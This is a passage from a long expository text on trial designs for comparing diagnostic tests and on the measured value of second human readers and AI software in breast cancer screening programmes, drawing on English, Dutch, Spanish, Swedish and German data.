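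The alternative is to give everyone both tests and, only when the results disagree, randomly assign which test the doctors follow. When the results agree, people receive the treatment that both tests indicate. Hooper and Díaz-Ordaz, in *Comparing diagnostic tests and biomarkers*, call this a randomised discordance trial.

Hot and colleagues show why this works. They write the overall effect of switching tests as a sum over four kinds of changed decision, which correspond to rescues, dismissals, new false alarms and clearances. Each kind contributes its frequency multiplied by its effect on the patient, and concordant cases contribute nothing. It follows that:

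*effect among discordant cases = overall effect / share of cases that are discordant*

If the tests disagree on 10% of people, the effect is ten times as large among those people as in the whole group. The number of people a trial must follow is proportional to the inverse square of the effect, so the discordance trial follows about a hundredth as many people as a trial of the whole group. It has to test ten people to find each discordant one, so it tests about a tenth as many.

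Elzner, Pepić and colleagues (2025), in *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate*, work through an example with two tests for blocked fallopian tubes. They assume that the tests disagree for 8.4% of women, and that 58% of these women have a baby within a year if doctors follow one test and 48% if they follow the other. A trial would need 780 such women, which means testing 9,286. On the same assumptions, a two-arm trial would need about 111,000 women.

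The table shows how the totals change with agreement if the benefit among discordant cases stays at ten percentage points. The two-arm figures are approximate.

| Agreement rate | People to follow, discordance trial | People to test, discordance trial | People to test and follow, two-arm trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 780 | 7,800 | 78,000 |
| 97% | 780 | 26,000 | 870,000 |
| 99% | 780 | 78,000 | 7,800,000 |

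At 97% agreement, the two-arm trial is out of reach for almost anyone, while the discordance trial is merely large.

These figures make the discordance trial look somewhat better than it is. Elzner and colleagues used the lowest disagreement rate that the two tests' accuracies allow, which means the better test is right every time the tests disagree. If the tests erred independently, they would disagree on about 21% of women, and the worse test would be right in many of those cases. The benefit among discordant women would shrink to four percentage points, and the trial would have to test about 23,000 women.

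Lu and Gatsonis (2012), in *Efficiency of study designs in diagnostic randomized clinical trials*, also found the paired design more efficient than the two-arm design, by an amount that depends on how often the tests disagree. Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing diagnostic tests*, calculated a nearly fourfold saving in recruitment from the paired design for one example from the literature.

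#### The MINDACT trial

The best-known trial of this kind, MINDACT, compared two tools for deciding which women with early breast cancer need chemotherapy after surgery. One used clinical facts such as tumour size, and the other measured the activity of 70 genes in the tumour. The trial enrolled 6,693 women, according to Steyerberg, de Wreede and colleagues in *Testing in Early Breast Cancer*. Women whom both tools rated low risk had no chemotherapy, and women whom both rated high risk had it. Women on whom the tools disagreed were randomly assigned to follow one or the other.

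There was already good evidence that the gene test was informative. *Gene signature evaluation as a prognostic tool* (Bogaerts, Cardoso and colleagues, 2006) describes an earlier study of stored tumours from 302 women who had not had chemotherapy. After ten years, 88 to 89% of the women with low genetic risk were alive, compared with 69% of those with high genetic risk. Within each genetic risk group, survival was almost the same whether clinical risk was low or high.

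Bogaerts and colleagues still wanted a randomised trial. The earlier study showed that the gene test could predict who would do badly, but nobody had tested whether using it to choose chemotherapy led to better decisions. The test also cost €2,000 per patient. Similarly, a reviewer giving a second opinion may be right about a case without the resulting action doing any good.

The planners expected about 1,920 discordant women, so disagreement was far more common than in mammography, and the saving over a two-arm trial was correspondingly smaller. MINDACT also could not reveal errors that the two tools shared. The trial gave chemotherapy to none of the women whom both tools rated low risk, so it had no comparison to show whether any of them would have benefited.

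#### When to randomise, and what staff should know

Researchers can randomise people before testing, when nobody knows whose results will be discordant, or afterwards, when only the discordant cases need randomising. But a doctor who knows that one test suggests cancer may be unwilling to let chance decide whether to act on it. *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* adds that staff who know the results conflict may treat the patient differently, and that recruiting patients at that point is harder.

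Hooper and colleagues recommend randomising before testing because it lets patients consent and be assigned at a single visit, and preserves the uncertainty that makes the trial ethical. Hooper and Díaz-Ordaz add that it avoids selection bias. It may reduce precision, because chance can leave the two groups with different mixes of disagreements. Simply comparing the two groups' outcomes is less precise than randomising after testing, but Hooper and colleagues show that estimating the separate parts of the effect and then combining them, as in a decision analysis, is equally precise.

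Hot and colleagues describe another solution, called random disclosure. Everyone has both tests, but staff see only one result, chosen at random, so they cannot know which cases are discordant. Researchers can analyse the study as either a two-arm trial or a discordance trial. One trial used a variant with a single test, assigning 150 women with suspected poor fetal growth to have an ultrasound result either revealed to their doctors or withheld. Such designs require withholding results, which would be hard to justify for a clear sign of cancer.

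Researchers should analyse the two directions of disagreement separately, however they randomise. Hot and colleagues note that it may be wise to follow a new test when it clears someone the old test flagged, but not when it flags someone the old test cleared. Following a reviewer could likewise be worthwhile only when they clear a case, or only when they flag one.

### Where two-arm trials are still needed

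A discordance trial assumes that neither test affects the other. That is reasonable for two laboratory tests on separate samples, and for two radiologists who cannot see each other's verdicts. The assumption fails if a reviewer sees the AI's answer before judging the case, because the reviewer then never gives an independent verdict. Researchers can measure how that arrangement performs only by assigning some cases to it and others to a different arrangement, then comparing the results. Such a two-arm trial also captures effects on arbitration and interval cancers that a paired study misses.

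Two-arm trials need many participants, and a negative result is hard to interpret. Hot and colleagues point out that the tests may have been equally accurate, the doctors may have made poor use of the results, or the treatment may not have worked. No participant has both tests, so the researchers cannot examine disagreements between the tests to find out which explanation is right.

If a trial keeps its samples, researchers can recover part of the missing comparison later. *Increasing power and robustness in screening trials by testing stored specimens* (2024) proposes applying the new test to stored samples from the control group once the trial is under way. Researchers can then concentrate on people whom the test flagged, or would have flagged, because only their care could have differed. The paper estimates that a test costs $100 to $300, compared with $1,000 to $3,000 to recruit a participant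 in the United States, and proposes testing only a sample of the control group to reduce the cost further. The method assumes that the test does not change outcomes for people it does not flag, which researchers can check by comparing those people across the two groups. Mammograms are already stored, so running an AI on a control group's images would cost even less.

#### A paired design that needs fewer tests

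*A Novel Design for Estimating Relative Accuracy of Screening Tests* (Alonzo and Kittelson, 2006) proposed a compromise called the randomised paired screen-positive design. Researchers randomly assign which of two tests each person has first. Only people with a positive first result go on to have the other test and the definitive diagnosis, so most people have just one test.

This seems to lose the cancers that only the second test would have found. But in the other group that test comes first, and researchers can combine the two groups. van de Ven and colleagues give a simple estimator for the relative sensitivity of test A compared with test B:

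*share of B's cancers that A also flags / share of A's cancers that B also flags*

The first share comes from the group that had test B first, and the second from the group that had test A first. In the Swedish counts, with the radiologist plus AI as A and the two radiologists as B, the shares would be 242/250 and 242/261. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.04 again. Splitting the same total number of women between the two groups would roughly double the variance but nearly halve the number of tests. That makes sense when a test is unpleasant or expensive, but is less attractive in mammography, where a second reading needs no new image.

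Randomisation does not protect this design if more people drop out of one group than the other. Van de Ven and colleagues reanalysed IMPROVE, a cervical screening trial that compared samples women took themselves with samples taken by a health worker. More women withdrew when they were assigned to the health worker first. Women who avoid screening tend to have a higher risk of disease, so the women who remained in the two groups may have differed in risk, which can bias Alonzo and Kittelson's original estimator. The estimator above avoids this problem because it uses only women whose disease the first test found, but it still assumes that the tests work equally well in both groups.

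Here too, small numbers of discordant cases can make some significance tests unreliable. In simulations with 5,000 people per group, a 1% disease rate and a standard test with 95% sensitivity, two common significance tests wrongly rejected the null hypothesis up to 7.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A likelihood ratio test controlled the error rate.

### Sampling the cases that both readers passed

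None of these designs counts joint misses. Researchers can estimate them directly by taking a random sample of the cases that both readers passed, determining whether each one is cancer, and scaling up the count. If they check one case in four and find 10 cancers, they estimate 40 joint misses.

The difficulty is that the sample must be large. The invented service would have to check about 24,000 cases to expect to find 10 of the 40 joint misses that reviewer one shares with the AI. Finding 10 would give an interval of roughly 19 to 74 for the true number of joint misses, which puts the AI's sensitivity between 82% and 88%. A sample of 1,000 with no cancers would still be compatible with up to almost 290 joint misses and a sensitivity from 63% to 91%.

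Checking a larger share of the suspicious cases can make the estimate of joint misses more precise. Suppose 36 of the 40 joint misses are among the 5% of passed cases with the highest AI risk scores. By sampling that 5% more heavily and the rest more lightly, the service could roughly halve the standard error without checking more cases overall. The service must then weight each case in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so a cancer found where it checked one case in 30 counts as 30 cancers. The low-scoring cases still need some checks because they may include cancers the AI cannot detect at all.

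Alonzo treats this as a missing-data problem, where the missing data are the true status of the unchecked cases. Researchers can correct for the gap if the decision to check a case depended only on recorded information, such as the two verdicts and the risk score. The correction is unreliable if staff chose cases that "looked odd" for reasons nobody wrote down.

Capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, underestimates the number of cancers both readers miss when they find the same cancers difficult. The method requires no checking of agreements, but it assumes that the two readers' detections are independent. Under that assumption, the expected number of joint misses is *bc*/*a*, where *a* is the number of cancers both readers find, and *b* and *c* are the numbers each finds alone. Reviewer one and the AI both find 580 cancers, the reviewer alone finds 60, and the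 AI alone finds 20, so the formula gives 60 × 20 / 580, or about 2, when the true number is 40.

### When the check depends on the verdict

If readers' verdicts influence who gets the definitive check, accuracy estimates can suffer from verification bias. Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2013) distinguish two forms that matter here in *Reducing decision errors in the paired comparison of the diagnostic accuracy*.

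Partial verification bias occurs when researchers check mainly the flagged cases and calculate accuracy from the checked cases alone. In the invented service, checking every case that reviewer one or the AI flags would reveal 660 cancers, of which the AI found 600. Its sensitivity would appear to be 91% instead of the true 86%. The error in specificity would be much larger, because the calculation leaves out nearly all the healthy women whom the AI correctly passed. The checked cases include 3,900 without cancer, of which the AI passed 1,500, so its specificity would appear to be 38% instead of almost 98%.

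Differential verification bias arises when researchers keep everyone in the analysis but use a weaker check for some. In cancer screening, flagged women may have a biopsy, while the others count as healthy unless symptoms appear during follow-up. Many women whose cancer both readers missed are therefore counted as healthy, which makes both readers' sensitivities look too high. The effect on specificity is negligible, as Ringham and colleagues note, because a few missed cancers make little difference among so many healthy women.

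Comparisons between two tests can also be biased, particularly if researchers compare the full range of scores instead of simple flags. Suppose test A needs only a moderate score to trigger a biopsy and test B needs a very high one. The study will confirm most of the cancers that A scores moderately but miss many that only B scores moderately, so the confirmed cancers will over-represent those that A detects well. *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests* calls this "paired screening trial bias", and in a severe case it can make the worse test look better. Ringham and colleagues propose a statistical correction, but it assumes that the two tests' scores follow a joint normal distribution. They advise researchers to simulate their own trial first to see whether they need the correction.

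The relative true positive fraction avoids most of these problems because it counts only confirmed cancers and needs no estimate of the unconfirmed ones. But it requires that a flagged cancer has the same chance of confirmation whichever reader flagged it, and arbitration can break that condition. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that arbiters leaned towards dismissing women whom only the AI had flagged, knowing that two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious. If the arbiters wrongly dismissed 8 such cancers, the ratio of 1.04 should have been 1.08. To check for wrongly dismissed cancers, researchers would have to follow up a sample of the dismissed cases too.

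## What a second human reader adds in routine screening

A screening programme with two readers can use its own records to estimate what the second one adds. It compares the cancers and recalls from double reading with those that would have followed from the first reader's decisions alone. In the largest such comparison, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, analysed a year of routine records from 33 centres in England. Of the 7,055 cancers found in 805,206 women, 627 (8.9%) were flagged only by the second reader.

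Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, made the same comparison for 99,013 Dutch mammograms. Posso, Carles and colleagues (2016), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, did so for 28,636 mammograms from one programme in Barcelona.

| | England | Netherlands | Barcelona |
|---|---|---|---|
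| Cancers, first reader alone | 6,428 | 616 | 137 |
| Cancers, two readers | 7,055 | 698 | 148 |
| **Change in cancers found** | **+10%** | **+13%** | **+8%** |
| Recalls, first reader alone | 38,295 | 2,928 | 1,322 |
| Recalls, two readers | 32,863 | 3,540 | 1,366 |
| **Change in recalls** | **−14%** | **+21%** | **+3%** |
| Disagreements | Arbitrated | All recalled | Arbitrated |

The gains in detection are fairly similar, but recalls fell in England and rose in the Netherlands.

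### Why recalls rise in one country and fall in another

The Dutch programme recalled every woman whom either radiologist flagged, without arbitration, so the second reader could only add recalls. These 612 extra recalls found 82 cancers and gave 530 false positives. About 13% of these women had cancer, compared with 21% of those the first reader flagged.

Under the Dutch rule, the English programme would have recalled 49,857 women (6.19%), compared with 4.76% for the first reader alone. Arbitration reduced the recall rate to 4.08%. Because this is below the first reader's rate, the arbiters must have cleared at least 5,432 women whom the first reader had wanted to recall. Arbiters can do this when the second reader disagrees with the first.

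On these counts, double reading with arbitration found 627 more cancers in England and spared about 6,000 women a false positive recall. If both figures are right, the second reader adds value before costs, however much weight a service gives to false positive recalls. In the Netherlands, the second reader adds value only if finding one more cancer is worth between six and seven more false positive recalls.

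Arbitration can miss cancers, though. Cooper and colleagues describe a Dutch laboratory exercise in which a third reader reviewed disagreements from blinded double reading and decided which women to recall. Compared with recalling every woman the first two readers disagreed about, the third reader's decisions were projected to lower the recall rate from 3.3% to 2.2% and sensitivity from 83% to 76%. The third reader might have decided differently with real patients.

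Arbitration does not always bring recalls below the first reader's level either. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) reports that in an earlier Dutch programme that used film, double reading with a consensus discussion raised referrals from 1.24% to 1.36%. A quarter of the 148 additional women had cancer. The first readers had referred so few women that there were probably few false alarms to clear. Ireland, by contrast, had the English pattern. AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?* reports that consensus review there lowered recalls without affecting detection.

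Some second readers look only for what the first one missed. Diagnostic Imaging describes such a system at Massachusetts General Hospital, where the second radiologist spent about five minutes on a batch of 60 or so cases that had taken the first about 90 minutes. The second look found 2.5% more cancers and added 0.27 percentage points to a recall rate of 6.5%. It could not remove any of the first reader's false alarms, because the hospital recalled a woman if either radiologist was concerned.

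### Cancers lost at arbitration

The English figure of 627 is the number of cancers that the first reader missed, the second reader flagged and the arbiters agreed to recall. A full account would subtract the cancers that the first reader flagged and the arbiters dismissed. Those women had no further tests, so their cancers were found only later.

Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026) provide some of the missing information in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*. They studied 401,682 women from the same English trial, all with blinded second readers, and counted cancers found at the screen, before the next screen, or at the next screen. The two readers agreed on 96.4% of the women. If we treat the second reader as the reviewer, the published counts give the size of all eight groups that determine a reviewer's value.

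| | Both flag | Only second reader flags | Only first reader flags | Both pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cancer** | 3,251 | 418 | 262 | 2,925 |
| **No known cancer** | 9,416 | 5,948 | 7,634 | 371,828 |

Fewer than one in 20 disagreements involved a woman with cancer. Many of the 2,925 cancers that both readers passed were probably too small to see, since some were diagnosed three years later.

The first reader flagged 3,513 of the women with cancer, and two readers with arbitration found 3,539 cancers at the original screen. If recalling all of those women flagged by the first reader had led straight to a diagnosis, a single reader would have found only 26 fewer cancers. That figure understates the gain from the second reader, because some of the tumours had yet to develop and some of the women did have tests, which found nothing. But the comparison shows that the number of cancers flagged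 only by the second reader is an upper estimate of the net gain.

Norwegian data suggest that arbiters do dismiss some cancers that one radiologist had flagged, but that the loss is moderate. Martiniussen and colleagues report that arbitration dismissed 27,008 women whom only one radiologist had flagged. Of these, 340 (1.3%) were diagnosed with breast cancer before or at the next screen, compared with about 0.5% of women whom both radiologists had passed. At the lower rate, about 150 of the dismissed women would have been diagnosed, so in perhaps 190 of the 340 cases the radiologist had flagged a real sign of cancer. Some of that excess may instead arise because women with ambiguous mammograms are at higher risk.

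The arbiters still sorted the cases well. Of the women they recalled after the two readers disagreed, 8% had cancer. Recalling all the women they dismissed would have meant about 80 more recalls for each of the 340 cancers found later, and the tests might not have found those cancers.

The measured gain also depends on which reader counts as the reviewer. Cooper and colleagues' figures imply that, of the 3,355 cancers English centres found with blinded reading, the second reader alone flagged 289 and the first alone flagged 129. Cooper and colleagues suggest that more experienced people may tend to read second. If so, part of the apparent value of a second opinion comes from the second reader's greater skill, and a programme that kept only its second readers would miss fewer cancers than the usual calculation implies. Individual skill also mattered in Duijm and colleagues' study, where two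 breast specialists among eight radiologists accounted for 25 of the 37 cancers that double reading added.

### Early detection or overdiagnosis

The cancers that only the second reader finds tend to be milder. In England, 30.5% of them were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts, compared with 22.0% of the cancers the first reader flagged. The invasive ones were smaller, averaging 14.2 mm across compared with 16.7 mm for those the first reader flagged, and had spread to fewer lymph nodes. Yee reports in *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* that 32.3% of the invasive cancers found only by the second reader were in the lowest grade, meaning their cells looked the least abnormal, compared with 24.7% of those flagged by the first.

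In Norway, cancers that only one radiologist flagged differed from the rest in the same ways. In the smaller Dutch series, the only clear difference was in grade.

A programme should find small, low-grade tumours if a second reader catches dangerous cancers sooner, but also if the second reader adds overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. An overdiagnosed woman may have surgery and other treatment she doesn't need. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues consider both explanations possible.

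The additional cancers vary considerably around these averages. In Yee's data, 14.9% of the additional invasive cancers were in the highest grade, and more than half of the additional DCIS was high grade. It is unlikely that all of these tumours were harmless. The Norwegian interval cancers in women whom arbiters had decided not to recall were no milder than other interval cancers. Their median size was 20 mm, and 42% had spread to the lymph nodes. However, a cancer that causes symptoms within two years is probably fast-growing, so these cases provide little evidence about slower tumours that only one reader notices.

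Estimates for screening as a whole cannot show how many of the cancers found only by second readers are overdiagnosed either. Dibden, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term effectiveness and overdiagnosis in the NHS breast screening programme*, followed 2.5 million women for up to 33 years. After adjustment, women who attended screening had 2 to 4% more breast cancer diagnoses than women who were not invited, which suggests little overdiagnosis. They add that the figure may be slightly higher today, because the women in the study were screened in the programme's early years with less sensitive film mammography. Second readers alone account for only about 9% of the cancers that English screening finds, so overdiagnosis could be much more common among those cancers even if the overall average is low.

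To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to follow women screened by one reader and women screened by two. The women with two readers should have fewer cancers later if the second reader brings diagnoses forward, but not if the additional cancers are overdiagnosed. The three programmes' records don't allow this comparison because every woman had two readers.

The uncertainty affects the case for the second reader differently in each country. The Dutch second reader contributed only additional detections, so the benefit shrinks with each one that was overdiagnosed. In England, the second reader also helped reduce false positive recalls, a benefit that does not depend on how dangerous the 627 cancers were.

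### Is the second reading worth its cost?

Posso and colleagues are the most sceptical of the three teams. They calculated that double reading in Barcelona cost €183,523 more than single reading and found 11 more cancers, six in situ and five invasive. That is €16,684 per extra cancer, compared with an average of €8,287 per cancer with single reading. They concluded that double reading did not appear cost-effective, though they called the results inconclusive.

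They argued in part that detection rates were "similar" (p = 0.768). That p-value matches a test that treats the reading strategies as separate groups of women, but the same women appear in each. The formula for paired comparisons gives an increase of 8%, with an interval from 3% to 13%, so the Spanish result is compatible with the English and Dutch ones. All of these results leave out any cancers that arbitration dismissed.

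The main disagreement is about cost. As expected, an additional cancer costs more to find than the average one, because the first reader has already found the easier cases. Whether €16,684 is too much depends on how much longer or better women live as a result, which Posso and colleagues did not estimate. Costs also vary between programmes. Coolen and colleagues put the Dutch programme's total cost at €66 per examination, with less than 10% going to the radiologists who read the images. If the two readings cost the same, the second cost at most about €4,000 per additional cancer, not counting the cost of testing the women recalled because of it.

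A cheaper option would be to use a second reader only where the task is hardest. Posso and colleagues tested this by limiting double reading to women attending for the first time, who have no earlier mammograms for comparison. This approach found only one more cancer than single reading, at a cost of €53,312. The other ten cancers that double reading added were all in women who had attended before.

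A much larger English dataset shows the same pattern. Quinn and colleagues' readers disagreed on 6.4% of first screens and 2.8% of later ones. But the second reader alone flagged cancers at about the same rate in both groups, 0.9 per 1,000 first screens and 1.1 per 1,000 later ones. A service that assigned second readers to first screens because disagreement was more frequent there would have found no more additional cancers per reading, and would have had more disagreements to settle.

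### When the second reader can see the first verdict

Cooper and colleagues compared blinded and unblinded second readers among 1,119,191 women in the English trial. The overall disagreement rate hardly differed, at 3.57% with blinding and 3.37% without. The larger gap described earlier, 38.6% against 33.0%, is for women the first reader had recalled.

Seeing the first reader's decision influenced the second reader only when that decision was a recall. After adjusting for age, reader and centre, Cooper and colleagues estimated that when the first reader passed a woman attending for the first time, the second reader flagged her 2.3% of the time, blinded or not. This may be because nearly every woman gets a pass, so the second reader learns very little from seeing one.

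When a second reader defers to the first reader's flag, centres that arbitrate only disagreements recall the woman without arbitration. First readers flagged 39,407 cases in the unblinded group, so a drop of 5.6 percentage points in disagreement would mean that second readers challenged about 2,200 fewer recalls. If arbiters would have cleared two-thirds of those women, about 1,500 were recalled unnecessarily. That is close to the observed gap in final recall rates, which were 4.16% without blinding and 3.96% with it. Cancer detection was about the same in both groups.

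Yet conformity may not explain the gap, because the first readers, who had no earlier opinion to copy, differed too. They recalled 5.35% of women where the second reader was unblinded and 5.09% where the second reader was blinded. This difference is larger than the difference in final recalls, which suggests that the centres varied in other ways, such as their readers' experience or the women they served. First readers may also behave differently when they know a colleague will see their opinion.

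Six centres used both blinded and unblinded reading, which allows a comparison less affected by differences between centres. Among their 179,573 women, the odds of recall were about 12% lower with blinding, similar to the result in the full data. This strengthens the case that blinding itself affects recall, but the comparison was not randomised, because the readers chose whether to work blinded.

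Without arbitration, a programme recalls a woman if either reader would, so a second reader's deference can affect the outcome only when the first reader has passed her. In a Dutch programme of this type, which Cooper and colleagues also discuss, sensitivity was 83% with blinding and 76% without, and blinded readers recalled more women. This would fit second readers deferring to passes, which the English data do not show. The effect of blinding, like that of the second reader, therefore depends partly on how the programme handles disagreements.

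How much a second reader defers seems to depend on who the first reader is. In the Scottish service that de Vries and colleagues studied, second readers agreed more with first readers who had more experience than they did, and an AI's opinion may influence readers in a similar way. Agreement varied greatly between the 81 pairs of readers, with kappa ranging from 0.21 to 0.96, but pairs that agreed more did not have higher or lower cancer detection rates. The study could have missed a modest relationship, because some pairs had read few mammograms and it had no data on interval cancers.

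### A single reader with a safety net

All these estimates of what a second reader adds treat the first reader's verdicts as those of someone reading alone, but the first readers knew that a colleague would look at the same mammogram. Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists might read differently without this "safety net". Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, in a passage quoted by Radiology Business, accept that people working alone might use a different threshold for recall.

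The bias could go either way. A first reader who trusts a colleague to catch missed cancers may pass doubtful cases that a lone reader would recall, so the records would overstate how many extra cancers are found by adding a second reader. But a first reader who expects arbiters to clear false alarms may flag more cases than a lone reader would, so single reading would look better at finding cancer than it is, and worse at avoiding false alarms. Readers in England had both incentives, while those in the Netherlands had only the first because nobody arbitrated there.

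The Dutch staff who took the mammograms also noted whether they would recall the woman. Both radiologists could see that note, so even "blinded" readers shared some information. If both radiologists passed a woman whom the staff member had flagged, a supervising radiologist looked again. These extra reviews led to 22 more recalls and the detection of 6 more cancers. Coolen and colleagues excluded both from their comparison.

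The problem is less severe when the first opinion comes from an AI. Mammography software gives an image the same score whether or not a person will check it, so its recorded results predict how it would perform alone better than a human first reader's do, provided the service would keep the same threshold. The human reviewer can still behave differently depending on how the AI and human readings are combined.

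Researchers have long known that the direct evidence is thin. Dinnes, Moss and colleagues (2001) found only 10 cohort studies that met their criteria, although about half of the countries with mammography screening had already adopted double reading. A better test would use a programme that changed from one reader to two. England made that change, and the Health Research Authority's *Second film-readers and Test threshold relaxation in Breast Screening* describes POSTBOx, a study designed to measure its effects on interval cancers, overdiagnosis and cost. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Patient Outcomes from Second Film-readers and Test Threshold Relaxation in Breast Screening* lists the study as completed, but the researchers do not appear to have published its results. They would also have to separate the second reader's effect from that of a lower recall threshold, another change POSTBOx set out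 to examine.

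## Prospective studies in which humans and AI read the same women

Researchers can use screening records to measure what a second human adds to a first, but not what a human adds to an AI. For that, the AI and the radiologists must judge the same women, and the programme must act on the AI's flags, because otherwise nobody finds out whether a woman flagged only by the AI had cancer. ScreenTrustCAD, the Stockholm study whose counts illustrated the paired design, met both conditions and also published results for the AI alone.

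### ScreenTrustCAD

Between April 2021 and June 2022, Capio Sankt Göran Hospital gave 55,581 women's mammograms three blinded readings per woman, two by different radiologists and one by Insight MMG, a commercial AI. Lunit, which makes Insight MMG, helped to fund the study. The 11 radiologists had a median of 17 years' experience. If any of the three readers flagged a woman, two radiologists who could see the AI's score and markings discussed her case and decided whether to recall her.

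Every flag went to arbitration, so Dembrower and colleagues could reconstruct four strategies by ignoring the flags of the readers each strategy left out. "One radiologist" always means the radiologist who read first.

| Readers before arbitration | Women sent to arbitration | Recalls | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| AI and one radiologist | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
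| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

One radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, easily meeting the study's 15% non-inferiority margin. AI alone found 2% fewer than two radiologists, with an interval from 7% fewer to 4% more, so it also met the margin. It led to about half as many recalls as two radiologists.

The AI and the radiologists found similar numbers of cancers, but not all in the same women. The AI did not flag 23 women whose cancers the radiologists found, and it flagged 19 whose cancers they missed. If we count a woman as flagged by the radiologists when either of them flagged her, they and the AI agreed on 91.5% of women. Of the 4,738 women on whom they disagreed, 42 had a cancer that the hospital could confirm.

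### The price of each added reader

Subtracting one row of the table from another gives the extra cancers and extra recalls that each reader brings.

| Reader added | Extra cancers | Extra recalls | Recalls per extra cancer | Break-even *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist, added to the AI | 15 | 695 | 46 | 1/45 |
| A second radiologist, added to those two | 8 | 160 | 20 | 1/19 |
| The AI, added to two radiologists | 19 | 87 | 5 | 1/3.6 |

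The last column uses the weight from the marginal value formula, which is the harm of one false alarm divided by the benefit of one detection. Of the 695 extra recalls in the first row, 680 were false positives, or about 45 for each cancer detected. Even before counting the cost of reading, adding that radiologist is worthwhile only if a service considers a false positive recall less than 1/45 as bad as a missed cancer.

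At the weight of 1/19 used in the earlier example, adding the first radiologist is equivalent to losing 21 detections, adding the second has no net effect, and adding the AI is equivalent to gaining 15. The Dutch programme, which recalled everyone either reader flagged, accepted between six and seven false positives for each cancer its second reader added. A service that took this ratio as its limit would add the AI to two radiologists but would not add either radiologist to the AI.

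That verdict on the radiologists depends on treating a recall as the harm to avoid. Most of the women recalled because of the first radiologist needed only more imaging. Only 54 of the 695 extra recalls led to a biopsy, and 39 of those biopsies found no cancer. That is between two and three negative biopsies for each cancer found, a ratio many services would probably accept.

Adding a radiologist again takes more human time per extra cancer found than adding the AI. Each radiologist has to read all 55,581 mammograms, whereas the AI requires human time only for the extra arbitrations. Suppose a reading takes 59 seconds, an average that de Vries and colleagues cite, and an arbitration takes as long as five readings. Then finding each extra cancer takes about 70 hours of radiologists' time when the first radiologist joins the AI, 125 hours when the second does, and 8 hours when the AI joins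 two radiologists.

The second radiologist adds fewer recalls for each extra cancer found than the first, even though later readers usually face diminishing returns. This is partly because women flagged by both radiologists but not by the AI all count towards the first. The arbiters recalled 57% of these women, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, and only 2.5% of those recalled had cancer.

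Chance may also explain part of the difference. With so few extra cancers, the 95% intervals run from 28 to 83 recalls per extra cancer for the first radiologist, 10 to 46 for the second and 3 to 7 for the AI. The AI clearly added the fewest recalls per extra cancer, but the data don't establish which radiologist added the most. Adding both radiologists to the AI at once finds 23 more cancers with 855 more recalls, or 37 recalls per cancer, and that figure doesn't depend on who read first.

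### The humans behind "AI alone"

The AI flagged 3,162 women, and human arbiters reduced that to 861 recalls, so the AI did not really work alone. Karolinska Institutet (2023), where several of the researchers work, stressed that a radiologist must still decide whether to recall a woman. The first row of the price table therefore compares a system that has human arbiters with one that also has a human reader.

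The arbiters seem to have contributed much more than the reader. They spared 2,301 women a recall. Nobody knows how many of those women had cancer, but at a weight of 1/19 the arbiters were worth having unless they dismissed more than about 115 cancers. Of the women in the Norwegian records whom one radiologist flagged and arbiters then dismissed, 1.3% were diagnosed with cancer before or at the next screen. The same share here would be 30 women, some of whose tumours would not yet have been visible. The arbiters discussed 3,162 cases, while a human reader would have had to look at 55,581.

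So the study gives much stronger support for having people check the AI's flags than for having a person also read everything the AI passes. That extra reading can find cancers that checking the flags cannot, but in Stockholm it found 15 of them and had large drawbacks.

These estimates are also less reliable because each woman was arbitrated only once, and all four strategies use that one decision. The arbiters had more information than they would have had under most of the strategies. At least one radiologist had also flagged 227 of the 246 cancers credited to the AI-only strategy. If the AI had been the only reader, the arbiters would have seen only the AI's flag for those women and might have decided not to recall some of them.

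Suppose they would have dismissed 11 of the 227 cancers if only the AI had flagged them, but upheld all 11 because a radiologist had flagged them too. If the number of healthy women recalled stayed the same, the first radiologist would add 26 detected cancers instead of 15, with about 27 recalls per added cancer instead of 46.

The bias could also run the other way. The arbiters dismissed 1,811 women whom only the AI had flagged, knowing that two colleagues had passed them. If the AI had been the only reader, the arbiters would not have had that reason to dismiss them and might have found more cancers. In that case, a human reader would sometimes make the system miss a cancer by passing a woman whom the AI had rightly flagged. A paired study cannot show which effect is larger. To find out, researchers would have to send some of the AI's flags to arbiters who don't know any other reader's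 verdict.

### The same calculation in Germany

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) used the same design with a different AI, Transpara, on 15,356 women at six sites of one German screening unit. Two of ten radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results, and every flag went to arbitration. The AI alone found 102 cancers with 424 recalls, the two radiologists found 105 with 689, and the three together found 115 with 838.

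The researchers averaged the results of pairing the AI with each of the ten radiologists, which gave 110 cancers and 704 recalls. The trade-offs between cancers found and recalls can then be compared with those from Stockholm.

| Reader added | Stockholm | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist, added to the AI | 15 cancers for 695 recalls (46 each) | 8 for 280 (35 each) |
| A second radiologist, added to those two | 8 for 160 (20 each) | 5 for 134 (27 each) |
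| The AI, added to two radiologists | 19 for 87 (5 each) | 10 for 149 (15 each) |

Adding the AI again led to the fewest recalls per cancer and adding the first radiologist to the most, though the differences were smaller and the numbers of cancers are very small. Rounding alone could change the German figures for the two radiologists, because the averaging gives 111 cancers in one calculation and 110 in another. With 111, the figures would be 31 and 34 recalls per cancer.

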